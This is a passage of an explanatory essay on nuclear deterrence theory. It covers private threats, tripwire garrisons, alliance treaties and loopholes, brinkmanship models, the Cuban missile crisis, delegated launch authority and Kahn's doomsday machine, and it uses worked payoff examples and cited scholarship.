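Public threats are supposed to make it harder for leaders to back down, so it is puzzling that leaders often prefer to make threats in private. Matthew Baum's *Going Private* examined American behaviour in international crises from 1946 to 1994 and found that presidents were less likely to speak publicly when national security interests were modest. Going public makes failure more politically damaging, and a small gain doesn't justify that risk. A president also can't be sure how the public will react, and if people oppose him, his threat becomes less credible than if he had not spoken publicly.

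Secrecy also makes it easier for the target to give in, because a public threat puts the target's honour at stake as well as the threatener's. Suppose a challenger would lose 5 by dropping his demand. If he persists, he gains 4 if the defender backs down and loses 12 if they fight. If the defender threatened him in private, the challenger would put the chance of a fight at 60 per cent. Persisting would then bring him 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 12 = −5.6 on average, which is worse than losing 5, so he would drop the demand.

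A public threat can be more believable than a private one and still fail where the private one would have worked. If the defender makes the threat in public, the challenger might put the chance of a fight at 80 per cent, which gives persisting an expected payoff of −8.8. But he would now have to back down in front of his own people. If that humiliation lowers his payoff from dropping the demand by another 6, to −11, he persists.

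In 2007, the political scientist Shuhei Kurizaki used a formal model to show that private threats can be as compelling as public ones in some crises, because a leader can give in to a private threat without facing the political consequences at home. The end of the Cuban missile crisis illustrates the advantage of secrecy, although the secret was a concession rather than a threat. Robert Kennedy privately told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey, on condition that Moscow kept quiet about it. President Kennedy probably could not have made that offer publicly.

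Private threats are easy to make and hard to believe because voters won't punish a leader for abandoning a threat they never heard. Anne Sartori argues that a government's reputation can make such threats credible. If a government is caught bluffing, others ignore its next message, so it has a reason to save its threats for the disputes it cares about most. This works best between governments that expect to deal with each other for years and that quarrel over things they could accept losing. A leader who could save their country from destruction by bluffing would hardly hold back to protect their credibility in later disputes.

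## Troops, treaties and weapons on an ally's soil

A private promise to an ally is as hard to believe as a private threat to an enemy, so states that protect others usually add visible commitments. The United States has signed defence treaties, stationed soldiers where an invader would have to fight them, and kept nuclear bombs on allied air bases. Researchers disagree about which of these measures deter adversaries.

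### What the Berlin garrison was for

A tripwire force consists of troops too few to stop an attack, placed so that their deaths would draw their country into the war. Schelling's example, in his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, was the Western garrison in Berlin, with about 12,000 men, 7,000 of them American. He asked what they could do against the Soviet army and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." His argument runs roughly as follows:

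1. The attacker cannot take the territory without killing some of the soldiers.
2. Their deaths make it much worse for the president to do nothing, because voters want revenge or because other governments would conclude that the United States abandons even its own troops.
3. Doing nothing is now worse for the president than fighting, so he fights.
4. The attacker foresees this and stays at home.

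The deaths are thus a source of *k*, the extra cost of holding fire. The president doesn't have to make a speech to create it. A small garrison is also much cheaper than an army that could hold the border. Schelling also thought West Berlin was too small for salami tactics, because the garrison could not ignore even a minor encroachment.

A tripwire's effect depends on the response it has to trigger. In the earlier examples, a *k* of 11 was enough to make a leader send an army to help an ally, but nuclear retaliation required more than 100. A few thousand deaths might bring in an American army, but they would hardly make a president sacrifice American cities for Berlin unless the conventional war then escalated out of control.

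### Would the public demand a war?

In *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), the political scientists Dan Reiter and Paul Poast doubt that soldiers' deaths reliably draw their country into a war. After attackers killed American peacekeepers in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993, the American public did not call for a wider war, and the troops eventually went home. When German submarines attacked two American destroyers in October 1941, killing 126 Americans, President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation and naval recruitment fell by 15 per cent. The comparisons are imperfect, because none of the men was guarding an ally's border and a peacekeeping mission is easier to abandon than a treaty.

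Some surveys do find that deaths matter. Tomz's respondents disapproved more strongly of a president who abandoned his threat if they read that 20 Americans had died in the first fighting. Graeme Davies and Robert Johns found a similar effect in a British survey about a prime minister who did nothing after four pilots died. But both leaders had publicly threatened to act. The deaths increased an existing audience cost, which doesn't show that deaths alone would create one.

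Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward tested the effect of troop presence more directly. In an experiment they describe in a 2018 article for the politics website Good Authority, 1,200 people recruited through Mechanical Turk each read five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another. The researchers randomly varied 15 features of the scenarios to estimate how much each one changed support for American intervention.

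| Feature of the scenario | Compared with | Change in support (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A few thousand US troops in the country | No troops | About +3 |
| Tens of thousands of US troops | No troops | About +3 |
| Alliance treaty with the United States | No treaty | About +5 |
| Even odds of success | Almost certain success | About −6 |
| Probable failure | Almost certain success | About −15 |
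| Several thousand US casualties expected | Several hundred | About −8 |
| More than 10,000 US casualties expected | Several hundred | About −17 |

A few thousand soldiers raised support as much as tens of thousands did, which fits the argument for tripwire forces, but the effect was tiny. Troops and a treaty together would add about 8 points to support, while a poor chance of winning would lower it by nearly twice as much. An invader strong enough to overrun a tripwire force is also likely to make the war look long and bloody, so an attack that kills the soldiers may also reduce support for avenging them.

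The troops in these scenarios were in the country but had not been attacked, so the experiment didn't show what happens after an attack on them. Musgrave and Ward tested this in two more experiments, which they report in *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021). Support for escalation rose only modestly when the troops were attacked, and people seemed to care more about revenge than about America's reputation.

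The desire for revenge gives some reason to think tripwires could work. McDermott and her co-authors suspected that people would be less furious about allies' deaths than about those of their compatriots, and a tripwire ensures that some of the dead are compatriots. But Reiter and Poast cite Rachel Stein's finding that a vengeful public doesn't push a reluctant leader into war. A leader can draw on the public's anger if he chooses the right words. If so, the size of *k* depends partly on the president, whose choices it is supposed to constrain.

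A tripwire that only slightly raised the chance of a response could still deter a challenger who feared nuclear retaliation. The threshold in the retaliation game was about 9 per cent, so raising the chance from 7 to 10 per cent would be enough. In a conventional war, the challenger might lose only as much as he hoped to gain. The chance of a response would then have to be above 50 per cent to deter him, and a few percentage points would rarely make the difference.

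### Winning before help arrives

Even if the soldiers' deaths would bring their country into the war, an attacker may hope to win before reinforcements land, which strategists call a fait accompli. A tripwire does little to deter an attacker who can do this within a week. Suppose that helping the ally leaves the president 10 points worse off than abandoning it if his army arrives while the ally is still fighting, but 40 points worse off if the army has to drive out an enemy who has dug in. If the soldiers' deaths make doing nothing 20 points worse, he will send the army if it can arrive in time, but not to liberate the ally after it has fallen.

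Reiter and Poast think Stalin reasoned this way about Korea. When the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked for his support in March 1949, Stalin first asked how many American troops were in the South. Kim said as many as 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of 60,000, and Stalin refused. By September the North Koreans estimated that 500 to 2,400 Americans remained, a force American officials called a "trip-wire". Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, insisting that it be quick so the Americans would have no time to organise resistance, but the United States still sent an army.

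Stalin kept worrying about American intervention even after a speech that January in which Secretary of State Dean Acheson seemed to leave South Korea outside the American defence perimeter. Soviet and Chinese officials privately dismissed the speech as a "smokescreen". This counts against the usual explanation, that the speech led Stalin to think the Americans wouldn't fight, and supports Reiter and Poast's view that he was counting on speed. It is less clear how much the troop withdrawal contributed, because between his two decisions the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb and the communists had won in China. Washington was also taking soldiers out, which is a different signal from putting a few thousand in.

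Belgium in 1914 is a clearer example of why credibility may not be enough. Britain had no troops there, but the German generals already expected it to enter the war and didn't much care, as long as its army arrived too late to slow the march on Paris. A British tripwire would only have confirmed what they already believed. A large British force might have worried them, since Alfred von Schlieffen, who devised the plan, wrote in 1912 that the march would be very difficult if the English army stood in the way. Reiter and Poast conclude that such a force could have prevented the First World War. That is a strong conclusion to draw from planning papers, especially as Belgium was neutral and would have been reluctant to admit foreign troops.

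Reiter and Poast also dispute Schelling's favourite example of a tripwire, the West Berlin garrison. In the Soviet and East German records opened since Schelling wrote, historians have found no plan to invade West Berlin in 1948, the 1950s or the early 1960s. The leaders discussed how to stop refugees leaving, win recognition for East Germany and perhaps cut off access to the city. Reiter and Poast infer that the garrison had no attack to deter. But governments may not bother to plan an attack that everyone considers suicidal, so the records would look the same if the garrison had been an effective deterrent. The Berlin case therefore cannot prove whether tripwires work.

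Larger studies give some support to the other side. *Being There* (Gartzke and Kagotani 2017), which uses data since the Second World War, found that deterrence of attacks on American allies was stronger when a larger share of American forces was on the ally's territory. Deterrence failed more often when a larger share was nearby but outside that territory. If only fighting power mattered, nearby forces ought to help too. Gartzke and Kagotani think that troops in the country show commitment, while troops nearby leave the challenger uncertain. But troops in the country can also start fighting sooner, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of their deaths. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, makes the bolder claim that in every country, a small force binds its government through nationalism. Musgrave and Ward's results make that hard to accept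 for the United States.

The dispute bears on how NATO defends the Baltic states. In 2016 NATO agreed to station four battle groups of about 1,200 troops each in Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. In a war game that year by the research organisation RAND, Russian forces reached the outskirts of Riga and Tallinn in about 60 hours. Reiter and Poast want either forces large enough to slow an invasion or fewer commitments. They concede that larger forces may cost more than voters will tolerate and could embolden an ally to provoke its neighbour.

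### Do the bombs add anything to the treaty?

During the Cold War, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sent nuclear weapons to more than 20 countries. In *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014) asked whether this protected the hosts. They used declassified documents and other historical sources to identify 23 foreign deployments and compared how often hosts and other countries came under attack in the second half of the twentieth century. They also compared countries with and without a nuclear-armed ally.

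*To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs* (2014) found that countries formally allied with a nuclear state were less likely to be attacked, and that these alliances deterred attacks far better than other alliances did. Stationing nuclear weapons on the ally's territory made no statistically detectable difference. The paper argues that "words, in this case, are as good as deeds" and that the case for keeping American bombs in Europe is particularly weak.

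A treaty mostly ties a government's hands, because abandoning the ally would damage the government's reputation, whereas nuclear weapons stationed abroad mostly sink costs. The finding therefore fits Fearon's view that leaders do better by tying their hands. Forward weapons might also deter by making an invasion more likely to turn nuclear. Schelling considered this their real value in a 1962 article, according to Arms Control Wonk. Fuhrmann and Sechser found no evidence that this effect made hosts safer either.

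Governments choose their allies, which complicates the result. If nuclear states sign treaties with countries they would defend anyway, challengers may be responding to that willingness rather than to the treaty. Weapons could also have gone to the allies in most danger, which would hide a real benefit. In a dissertation on why the United States placed nuclear weapons where it did, Sorg found evidence that it was reassuring allies and projecting power, but not that it was pursuing extended deterrence. This makes the second problem look smaller, since many of the deployments may not have been signals to challengers.

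The small number of deployments is a bigger problem. Suppose each of the 23 hosts kept the weapons for 20 years, and a country protected only by a treaty had a 1 per cent chance of being attacked each year. There would be 4.6 attacks on average if the weapons had no effect, and 2.3 if they halved the risk. But even if the weapons had no effect, there would be two or fewer attacks about one time in six by chance. With so few cases, a study could easily miss a worthwhile effect. Fuhrmann and Sechser's evidence that nuclear alliances deter attacks is therefore stronger than their evidence that stationing nuclear weapons on an ally's soil does not.

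### Treaties with a way out

American alliance treaties contain provisions that let the United States stay out of a war. Some cover only a particular area, and some require intervention only if Congress formally declares war. Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty requires each member to take "such action as it deems necessary", which could mean sending an army or only relief supplies.

Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, reports that every alliance treaty since 1945 has flexible wording of this kind. He finds no clear violation of any of them, but a government can hardly violate a treaty that lets it decide what to do. When governments want a firmer commitment, they issue a statement about how they read the treaty, and usually commit themselves no more than they must. Reiter uses this evidence to argue more broadly that states avoid binding themselves to fight.

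Reiter similarly finds that neither Truman, Eisenhower nor Kennedy sent small contingents to Europe in order to tie his own hands. This is useful evidence about what the presidents wanted, but troops can bind a president who never intended to be bound, as Chiang's troops did on Quemoy.

The best reply to Reiter is that a loophole can be legal and still be costly to use. Suppose Russia seized an Estonian border town and the American president sent only money and a formal protest. His lawyers could defend this under Article 5, but the Poles and the Japanese would trust American promises less, and his opponents at home would accuse him of betraying an ally. Those reactions make up *k*, and the treaty's wording reduces it only if the people who are angry accept that wording as a justification. In 1964 Lyndon Johnson believed that the Manila Pact, a 1954 treaty on the defence of South-East Asia,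 obliged him to defend South Vietnam, even though he knew it gave him ways to stay out. Reiter treats this case as an exception, because Johnson and other presidents used the pact's flexibility to stay out of several other conflicts.

Fuhrmann and Sechser found that alliances with nuclear states deter well, which would be odd if loopholes made treaties worthless. Reiter instead credits peacetime coordination between allies' forces, which makes them stronger. Coordinating with nuclear states should add more strength, since they tend to have powerful conventional forces too. It seems plausible that the treaty commitment deters and also that the added strength does, and comparing nuclear with ordinary alliances can't show which explanation is right.

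The political penalty for using a loophole also depends on who would impose it. *Alliance Commitment in an Era of Partisan Polarization* (2023), which tests how partisan cues affect American voters' support for South Korea, cites an argument by Musgrave that polarisation has eroded domestic support for American hegemony. If voters take their opinion of an ally from their party, a president whose party has turned against that ally could use a loophole with little penalty.

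### American guarantees in 2026

A president can also weaken a guarantee without changing the treaty. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Will Everyone Get Nukes* describes a president who declares that the United States won't defend an ally that spends too little on its own forces. The United States could keep nuclear-capable aircraft in Europe and still fly bombers after every North Korean missile test, but allies know that the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Such a declaration probably also lowers *k*, because nobody could later accuse him of breaking his word.

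The American nuclear bombs in Europe show how a sunk cost can lose its value as a signal. Perry World House's *Extended Nuclear Deterrence* reports that the latest version, the B61-12, took ten years and about $10 billion, and is now fully deployed to NATO in much smaller numbers than its predecessors. It describes this investment as demonstrating America's "previous" commitment. The spending is evidence of the resolve of the governments that made it, but a challenger wants to judge the resolve of the current government.

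In June 2026 Jennifer Lind and Daryl Press argued in Foreign Affairs that the nuclear umbrella is losing its credibility long after the Cold War. They warn that vulnerable allies may rush to build their own arsenals unless Washington reforms its strategy, according to the Dickey Center's *Lind/Press in Foreign Affairs* (2026). This fits Press's earlier finding that leaders judge threats by present power and interests. If America's interest in Europe has shrunk, it is doubtful that more weapons would restore the umbrella's credibility. In *More Is Not Better*, Albessard (2026) warns of the risks of building up the American arsenal for the allies' sake, and Fuhrmann and Sechser's results give some reason to doubt the benefits.

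Restoring a guarantee's credibility might not keep every ally from building a bomb. The chapter *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire* describes how allies who believe a guarantee may still react against it by distancing themselves from the protector or acquiring nuclear weapons of their own. Presumably some of them fear a nuclear war fought on their behalf more than they fear abandonment.

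The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026) considers what might replace the US nuclear guarantee: new nuclear states, existing nuclear states that protect more allies, and large numbers of precise conventional weapons. These might strengthen deterrence, but they would also make crises less predictable. A nuclear threat from an ally with its own bomb is easier to believe than one from a protector, because the ally would be avenging its own cities, but this is true only if the attack is devastating. If Russia took one Estonian border town, for example, a nuclear-armed Estonia's threat would be about as hard to believe as America's.

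## Threats that raise the risk of losing control

A government that would never choose to start a nuclear war over an Estonian border town can still take a step that might lead to one. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance" and gave it a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. It is usually called brinkmanship, which means deliberately raising the risk of a war that neither side would choose to start. The word began as an insult, which Arms Control Wonk traces to a campaign event in February 1956, where Adlai Stevenson, Eisenhower's opponent in the 1952 presidential election, accused Dulles of boasting about "the art of bringing us to the edge of the nuclear abyss".

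### Two climbers and a cliff

Schelling imagined two climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. One wants the other to give in to a demand. He can't credibly threaten to jump, because he would die too. But he can move closer to the edge, stand on one foot or dance on loose gravel, where he might slip and drag them both over. The other climber may give in to make him stop. This works only if the footing is bad, because if the ground were firm and the edge clearly marked, he could stand right beside it without frightening the other climber.

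*We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) describes brinkmanship as "a deliberate and controlled loss of control". The leader decides how much risk to create and leaves the rest to chance, but must be able to remove the risk quickly once the other side complies.

Suppose a side gains *v* by holding out instead of giving way, and loses *c* if there is a war. As in the challenger's decision in the retaliation game, holding out is worthwhile as long as the chance of war, *r*, is less than

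*v*/(*v* + *c*).

With *v* = 10 and *c* = 100, the limit is about 9 per cent, as before, and with *v* = 25 it is 20 per cent. In a contest of risk each side has a limit, which is its resolve as Powell defines it.

Running a risk of war can make sense even when carrying out the threat would not. When the victim was an ally, the defender got −20 by doing nothing and −120 by retaliating, so he did nothing. He could instead send ships into the area, creating a 12 per cent chance of nuclear war. If that would save the ally whenever war doesn't break out, his average payoff is −14.4, which is better than −20. The challenger, who would gain 10 or lose 100, averages −3.2 by holding out, so he should give way. With these payoffs, any risk between about 9 and 17 per cent would work, because the challenger would do better to hold out if the risk were lower and the defender would do better to do nothing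 if it were higher.

### When nobody knows the other's limit

If the risk rises in steps, the side with a 9 per cent limit should drop out before the side with a 20 per cent limit. When both sides know these limits, the side with the lower limit knows it would lose, so it gives way at the start or never makes a demand. A real crisis therefore requires some private information about resolve. Each step is then a costly signal because the side taking it accepts a greater risk of war.

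The total risk of war can climb well past what either side would have accepted at the start. A leader who would accept at most a 9 per cent risk might take a step that carries a 5 per cent risk because he thinks the other side will probably give in straight away. If it doesn't, he faces the same choice again, and the risk he has already survived no longer counts towards his limit. Over five such steps, the overall chance of war is 23 per cent.

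*Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell 1988) models a crisis in which neither state knows the other's resolve. In the model, the more resolved state may lose, and a state's chance of prevailing may even fall as its resolve increases. Powell therefore concludes that calling brinkmanship a contest of resolve is misleading.

An example with invented figures shows how the more resolved side can lose. A challenger makes a demand and takes a step that carries a 2 per cent risk of war. The defender can give way or reply with a step that carries a 10 per cent risk. He would gain 25 by winning and lose 100 in a war, so he would accept a risk of up to 20 per cent to win. Six challengers in ten are resolved and would never back down, so the defender would have to give way to them in the end. The other four are weak. They would accept a risk of only up to 9 per cent, and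 would back down if he replied.

The defender gains from replying only if the challenger is weak and war is avoided, so his average payoff from replying is 0.9 × 0.4 × 25 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. He therefore gives way, even to a weak challenger who would have borne less than half as much risk. The 10 per cent risk was well within the defender's limit, but replying was too unlikely to win him anything.

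Greater resolve can also hurt a state when the other side knows about it. Suppose only three challengers in ten are resolved. If all the weak challengers made demands, the defender would always resist, so in equilibrium only about a third of them make demands, and the defender gives way to 60 per cent of all demands. If the prize is worth 15 to a weak challenger instead of 10, bluffing is more tempting. The defender must resist more often to remove that temptation, so it gives way to only 48 per cent of demands, and weak challengers get the prize less often even though they value it more.

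Powell also found that reducing misperception may make a crisis less stable. Suppose the challenger in the example is in fact weak. A defender who thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of this gives way, so the only risk of war is the 2 per cent created by the challenger's own step. A defender who starts out thinking the chance is 70 per cent is closer to the truth, but he resists four demands in ten, and the risk of war after a demand rises to about 6 per cent.

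Kenkel and Schram (2024) find that in contests of nerve, more resolved states generally take greater risks and do better. This need not contradict Powell. In the example, resolved challengers do better than weak ones when the defender can't tell them apart, but weak challengers still do worse when they are known to want more. Kenkel and Schram also find that when resolve affects how hard a state competes at lower levels of force, the more resolved side may choose less risky or less decisive measures. A government that holds back may therefore be weak, or it may be resolved but have a better option than raising the risk.

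### Limited retaliation

Leaders who don't want to rely on chance could try hurting the enemy a little at a time. *Nuclear Deterrence and the Strategy of Limited Retaliation* (Powell, 1989) models a crisis in which each state inflicts limited damage to make its threat of further damage more credible. Schelling's aid donor used the same method, and a defender who can destroy a single air base could do the same.

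Suppose each exchange of limited strikes inflicts a loss of 5 on both sides. A defender who would lose 20 by abandoning an ally won't accept a loss of 100 to save it, but he may well accept a loss of 5. If the ally were worth only 4 to him, he wouldn't accept even a loss of 5, however sure he was that the challenger would then give up. His opening strike therefore proves that the ally is worth at least 5 to him, and each further exchange makes more of the governments with little at stake back down.

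A certain loss of 5 equals the average loss from a 5 per cent risk of losing 100, so the bidding works in much the same way, and Powell (1990) treats limited retaliation and threats that raise the risk of losing control as fundamentally similar. The practical difference is that limited retaliation kills people from the first move. In the 1989 model, states prefer relatively small and less destructive strikes, which makes sense if the aim is to signal. But limited retaliation also risks a loss of control if the enemy might not recognise a strike as limited while warheads are landing, or if either government might be unable to stop.

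### How armies change the risk

The balance of military strength plays almost no part in the standard models of brinkmanship. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), Powell added a trade-off between power and risk. Suppose a small force gives a challenger a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 2 per cent risk of nuclear war, while a large force raises these to 90 and 10 per cent. If the prize is worth 10 and nuclear war would mean a loss of 100, the small force yields 3.9 on average and the large one −1.9, so the challenger sends the small one. For a prize worth 100, the challenger would send the large one. Powell's main result is that a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve.

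*Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) argues that a bigger force can also lower the risk of losing control by ending the war sooner. Evenly matched armies tend to fight longer, and every extra week brings more chances for a false alarm, a misread map, or an attack on communications that the enemy needs to control its nuclear weapons.

In Schram's model, the defender chooses an army before the challenger decides whether to attack. The size of the army determines *p*, the defender's chance of victory if the war stays conventional. The war turns nuclear at a rate *n* and ends conventionally at a rate α/(*p*(1 − *p*)), where α sets how quickly wars end in general. The chance that it turns nuclear is therefore

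*n* / (*n* + α/(*p*(1 − *p*))).

If *n* is 0.01 a week and α is 0.025, an evenly matched war lasts about nine weeks on average and has a 9 per cent chance of turning nuclear. If one side has a 90 per cent chance of victory, the average length falls to about three and a half weeks and the chance of the war turning nuclear falls to about 3.5 per cent.

Nuclear risk makes war worse for both sides, which can help or hurt the defender. To deter an attack, he needs an army good enough that the challenger would be worse off fighting and that he himself would rather fight than give in. The table gives the smallest *p* that satisfies both conditions, assuming that the territory is worth 10 to the challenger and that each side loses 0.5 per week of fighting and 100 in a nuclear war.

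| Value of the territory to the defender | *p* needed with no nuclear risk | *p* needed with nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 67% |
| 80 | 50% | 17% |

A defender who values the territory at 80 would fight in any case, so the risk frightens only the challenger and a much smaller army is enough. A defender who values it at 20 is also frightened and needs a larger army to make fighting worthwhile. Schram thinks this helps explain why the West relied on nuclear risk to defend West Germany but avoided it in Vietnam, and why Eisenhower found it hard to replace soldiers with nuclear weapons.

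His model also implies that governments may strike harder when they fear nuclear war, because they want the fighting over quickly. He applies this to the Soviet suppression of the Hungarian uprising in 1956 and to India's actions in Kashmir in 2019, where he says Powell's model would predict restraint. Powell's model better fits the Kargil War of 1999, in which India and Pakistan both held back. Hungary only weakly supports Schram's model, since governments have many ordinary reasons to crush a revolt quickly. He also leaves aside the possibility that a larger opening attack is more likely to provoke a nuclear response, which could cancel the benefit of a shorter war.

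*Threading the Needle* (2025) proposes that a state can coerce a nuclear-armed adversary by threatening a limited conventional success, if its forces can achieve it without crossing the escalation thresholds the state wants to respect. The target would give in mainly because it expected to lose something, and the risk of nuclear war would be a side effect that the coercing state tries to limit.

### Somebody still has to choose

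In most of these models, nuclear war breaks out by chance. Pauly and McDermott object that somebody still has to decide to launch. A radar can give a false warning and a pilot can stray over a border, but the leader then chooses how to respond. As in the retaliation game, even a leader who believes that missiles are on their way may have no reason to fire back. If everyone were sure that leaders would behave rationally, accidents would give nobody leverage.

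As Pauly and McDermott point out, Powell had noticed that Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" relies on an irrational act. Powell thought limited retaliation was a better model once neither side could destroy the other's forces. Pauly and McDermott keep Schelling's threat but look for the element of chance in human psychology. They identify three sources of risk: accidents, failures of self-control and failures to control other people. Anger or humiliation might make a leader do something he had not planned, and neither he nor his enemy can be sure beforehand how he will react.

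This argument is right about how a war would start, but it doesn't change the arithmetic, because *r* can include the chance that a president loses his temper. It matters more for how a government can use the risk, because nobody can adjust a president's temper to produce a 12 per cent chance of war the way an admiral can send six ships instead of three. Delegating the decision to officers, or automating it, might give a government a different way to create risk.

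The idea that leaders lose control of events comes in large part from July 1914. In the roundtable *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023), Hymans recalls Trachtenberg's argument that the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, gave up control rather than losing it, deciding after weeks of strain to let events take their course. Other historians dispute this. Another contributor, Joshua Rovner, suggests that brinkmanship threats may produce neither leverage nor escalation.

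Reiter is sceptical for a different reason. He argues that states avoid binding themselves to fight, and he likewise finds that leaders don't deliberately create risks of accidental war. He also finds that fear of an accident has almost never won a crisis. If he is right, Schelling's strategy works in theory, but governments are too cautious to use it.

### The Cuban missile crisis

The usual test case is the Cuban missile crisis. In mid-October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. Kennedy's advisers at first discussed only air strikes and an invasion, but on 22 October he announced a naval blockade. On 28 October Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

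A blockade could stop more missiles from reaching Cuba, but it couldn't remove the ones already there. Dixit and colleagues interpret the blockade as brinkmanship, in which Kennedy was in effect telling Khrushchev that he had started something he might not be able to stop, and that only a Soviet withdrawal could end the danger. Kennedy put the chance of war at 20 per cent on the day the blockade took effect, and reportedly later put it at between one in three and even.

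Anyone who accepts a 20 per cent risk of war must value winning at at least a quarter of what he would lose in one. That is hard to believe if the loss is a large part of the American population, especially as McNamara thought the missiles did not change the military balance at all. But Kennedy expected Khrushchev to use them to force the Western powers out of Berlin, so giving way might have led to another crisis just as dangerous. Daniel Ellsberg, then a junior member of a working group, put the risk much lower, at between one in a thousand and one in a hundred, because he thought American nuclear superiority would force Khrushchev to back down. He later decided that his seniors had been right, and that people at his level had not known how much control they were losing.

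Dixit and colleagues also put figures on the crisis, using a game with one step for each of its thirteen days. The winner gains 1 and the side that gives way loses 1. In a war, each side loses between 0 and 10, and only that side knows how much. If neither gives way, the probability of war starts at 1 per cent and rises every day. In their solution, the risk on the last Saturday is close to 50 per cent and the cumulative risk is close to 60 per cent. They stress that their inputs, which include the daily risks, are guesses, so the 60 per cent is not a measurement. More usefully, the model implies that to hold out for so long, the two governments must either have been unusually willing to risk war or have underestimated the danger until the last two days.

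Much of the record supports Reiter's view that leaders try to avoid such risks. Kennedy told the navy to let obviously harmless cargo ships through and to draw the blockade line closer to Cuba to give the Soviets more time to think. Khrushchev's government turned back the ships carrying its longest-range missiles and ordered its commander in Cuba not to use nuclear weapons. Much of the danger came from people who did not follow their leaders' wishes. The American navy mostly kept to its standard procedures. Air Force General Curtis LeMay sent nuclear bombers past their usual turning points without asking the president. On 27 October a Soviet officer in Cuba shot down a U-2 without Moscow's approval. Kennedy was not manipulating these risks, and he didn't know about all of them.

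The timing also counts against the idea that accidents made Khrushchev back down. The Soviet leadership had decided by 22 October, before Kennedy's speech, not to let the dispute lead to war. By the 25th it was willing to remove the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba. The most alarming incidents happened on the 27th, so they can explain why Khrushchev hurried at the end, but not why he was ready to withdraw.

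Khrushchev seems to have paid closer attention to what the Americans might do on purpose. On October 26 he offered to withdraw the missiles in return for only a promise not to invade Cuba. Then he saw that the navy was enforcing the blockade gently and that an influential American columnist had suggested trading the missiles in Turkey, so he asked for those to be removed as well. Kennedy's advisers worried that the blockade put too little pressure on Khrushchev. Bundy thought that "a plateau here is the most dangerous thing". By the 27th they had planned an air strike for the following Monday or Tuesday, and Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that they needed an answer within a day. Khrushchev appears to have decided to back down before that message reached him.

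Schelling's argument still applies in part, because although an American air strike would have been deliberate, nobody knew what would follow it. It might have led to a Soviet attack on Berlin, which NATO could not have stopped with conventional forces, and then to nuclear war. Khrushchev could fear that sequence without expecting an accidental launch. Reiter is probably right that leaders did not set out to create accidents in Cuba, but fear of uncontrolled escalation seems to have been part of why a conventional attack was so frightening.

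The accidents themselves fit Pauly and McDermott's argument. When an American U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace on the 27th, Khrushchev only protested. The same day, American ships confronted a Soviet submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo. According to the historian Serhii Plokhy, the submarine had surfaced at night, with the temperature inside above 50 degrees and the air thick with carbon dioxide, when American aircraft dropped flares to photograph it. The captain thought he was under attack, ordered a dive and told the crew to prepare the torpedo. Another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, was still outside because a signals officer had got stuck in the conning tower with his searchlight. Arkhipov saw an American destroyer signal an apology, and the captain cancelled the order. In the more familiar account, three officers had to agree to fire the torpedo and Arkhipov refused.

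On either account, a chance event brought the two countries close to war and someone then chose not to start one. But the Americans didn't know about the torpedo, so it could not have put pressure on Kennedy.

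## Handing the decision to officers, machines or a seemingly mad leader

On the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev and the officers of a Soviet submarine each had an excuse to use force but decided against it. A challenger who expects such hesitation has less to fear. A defender may therefore try to hand the decision to someone or something less likely to hesitate, such as a field commander, a computer, or a leader who doesn't seem to care what happens.

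### Commanders with permission to fire

Schelling compared giving a notoriously aggressive general authority over weapons with hiring thugs to collect extortion money. The victim may doubt that the boss would hurt him but believes that the thug would.

Delegation can strengthen deterrence even if commanders are no more willing to retaliate than the president, because they may still be able to act after he is dead. Suppose one president in five would retaliate, but a surprise attack has a 70 per cent chance of killing him before he can give an order. The chance of retaliation is then 0.3 × 0.2 = 6 per cent, which is below the 9 per cent needed to deter in the retaliation game. If a commander takes over when the president dies, and one commander in five would fire, the chance rises to 20 per cent, which is enough to deter.

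Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, reported that American commanders could order retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Versions of this authority existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, also say that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. When Kennedy took office in January 1961, Bundy warned him that a commander who faced a substantial Soviet military action and couldn't reach the president could start a nuclear war on his own initiative.

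Washington kept these permissions secret, so they probably did little to deter the Soviets, although Soviet planners may have guessed they existed. Washington seems to have meant them mainly to make sure somebody could retaliate.

Delegation also makes unauthorised or mistaken use more likely. A commander who has lost contact with the capital may not know whether an enemy has destroyed it or a cable has failed. A government practising brinkmanship might even welcome this risk, since it makes an enemy more afraid of starting a crisis. But the commander still has to choose whether to retaliate, and if his country's cities are gone, he has no more to gain by it than the president would have had.

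### Kahn's doomsday machine

A computer programmed to retaliate would do so, because it has no cities to lose and no scruples. In his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, which Air Force Magazine excerpted in *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), Herman Kahn imagined a device, costing perhaps $10 billion, that could destroy all human life. Its builders would bury it thousands of feet underground and connect it to a computer and hundreds of sensors across the United States. If the sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions on American territory, the computer would set it off.

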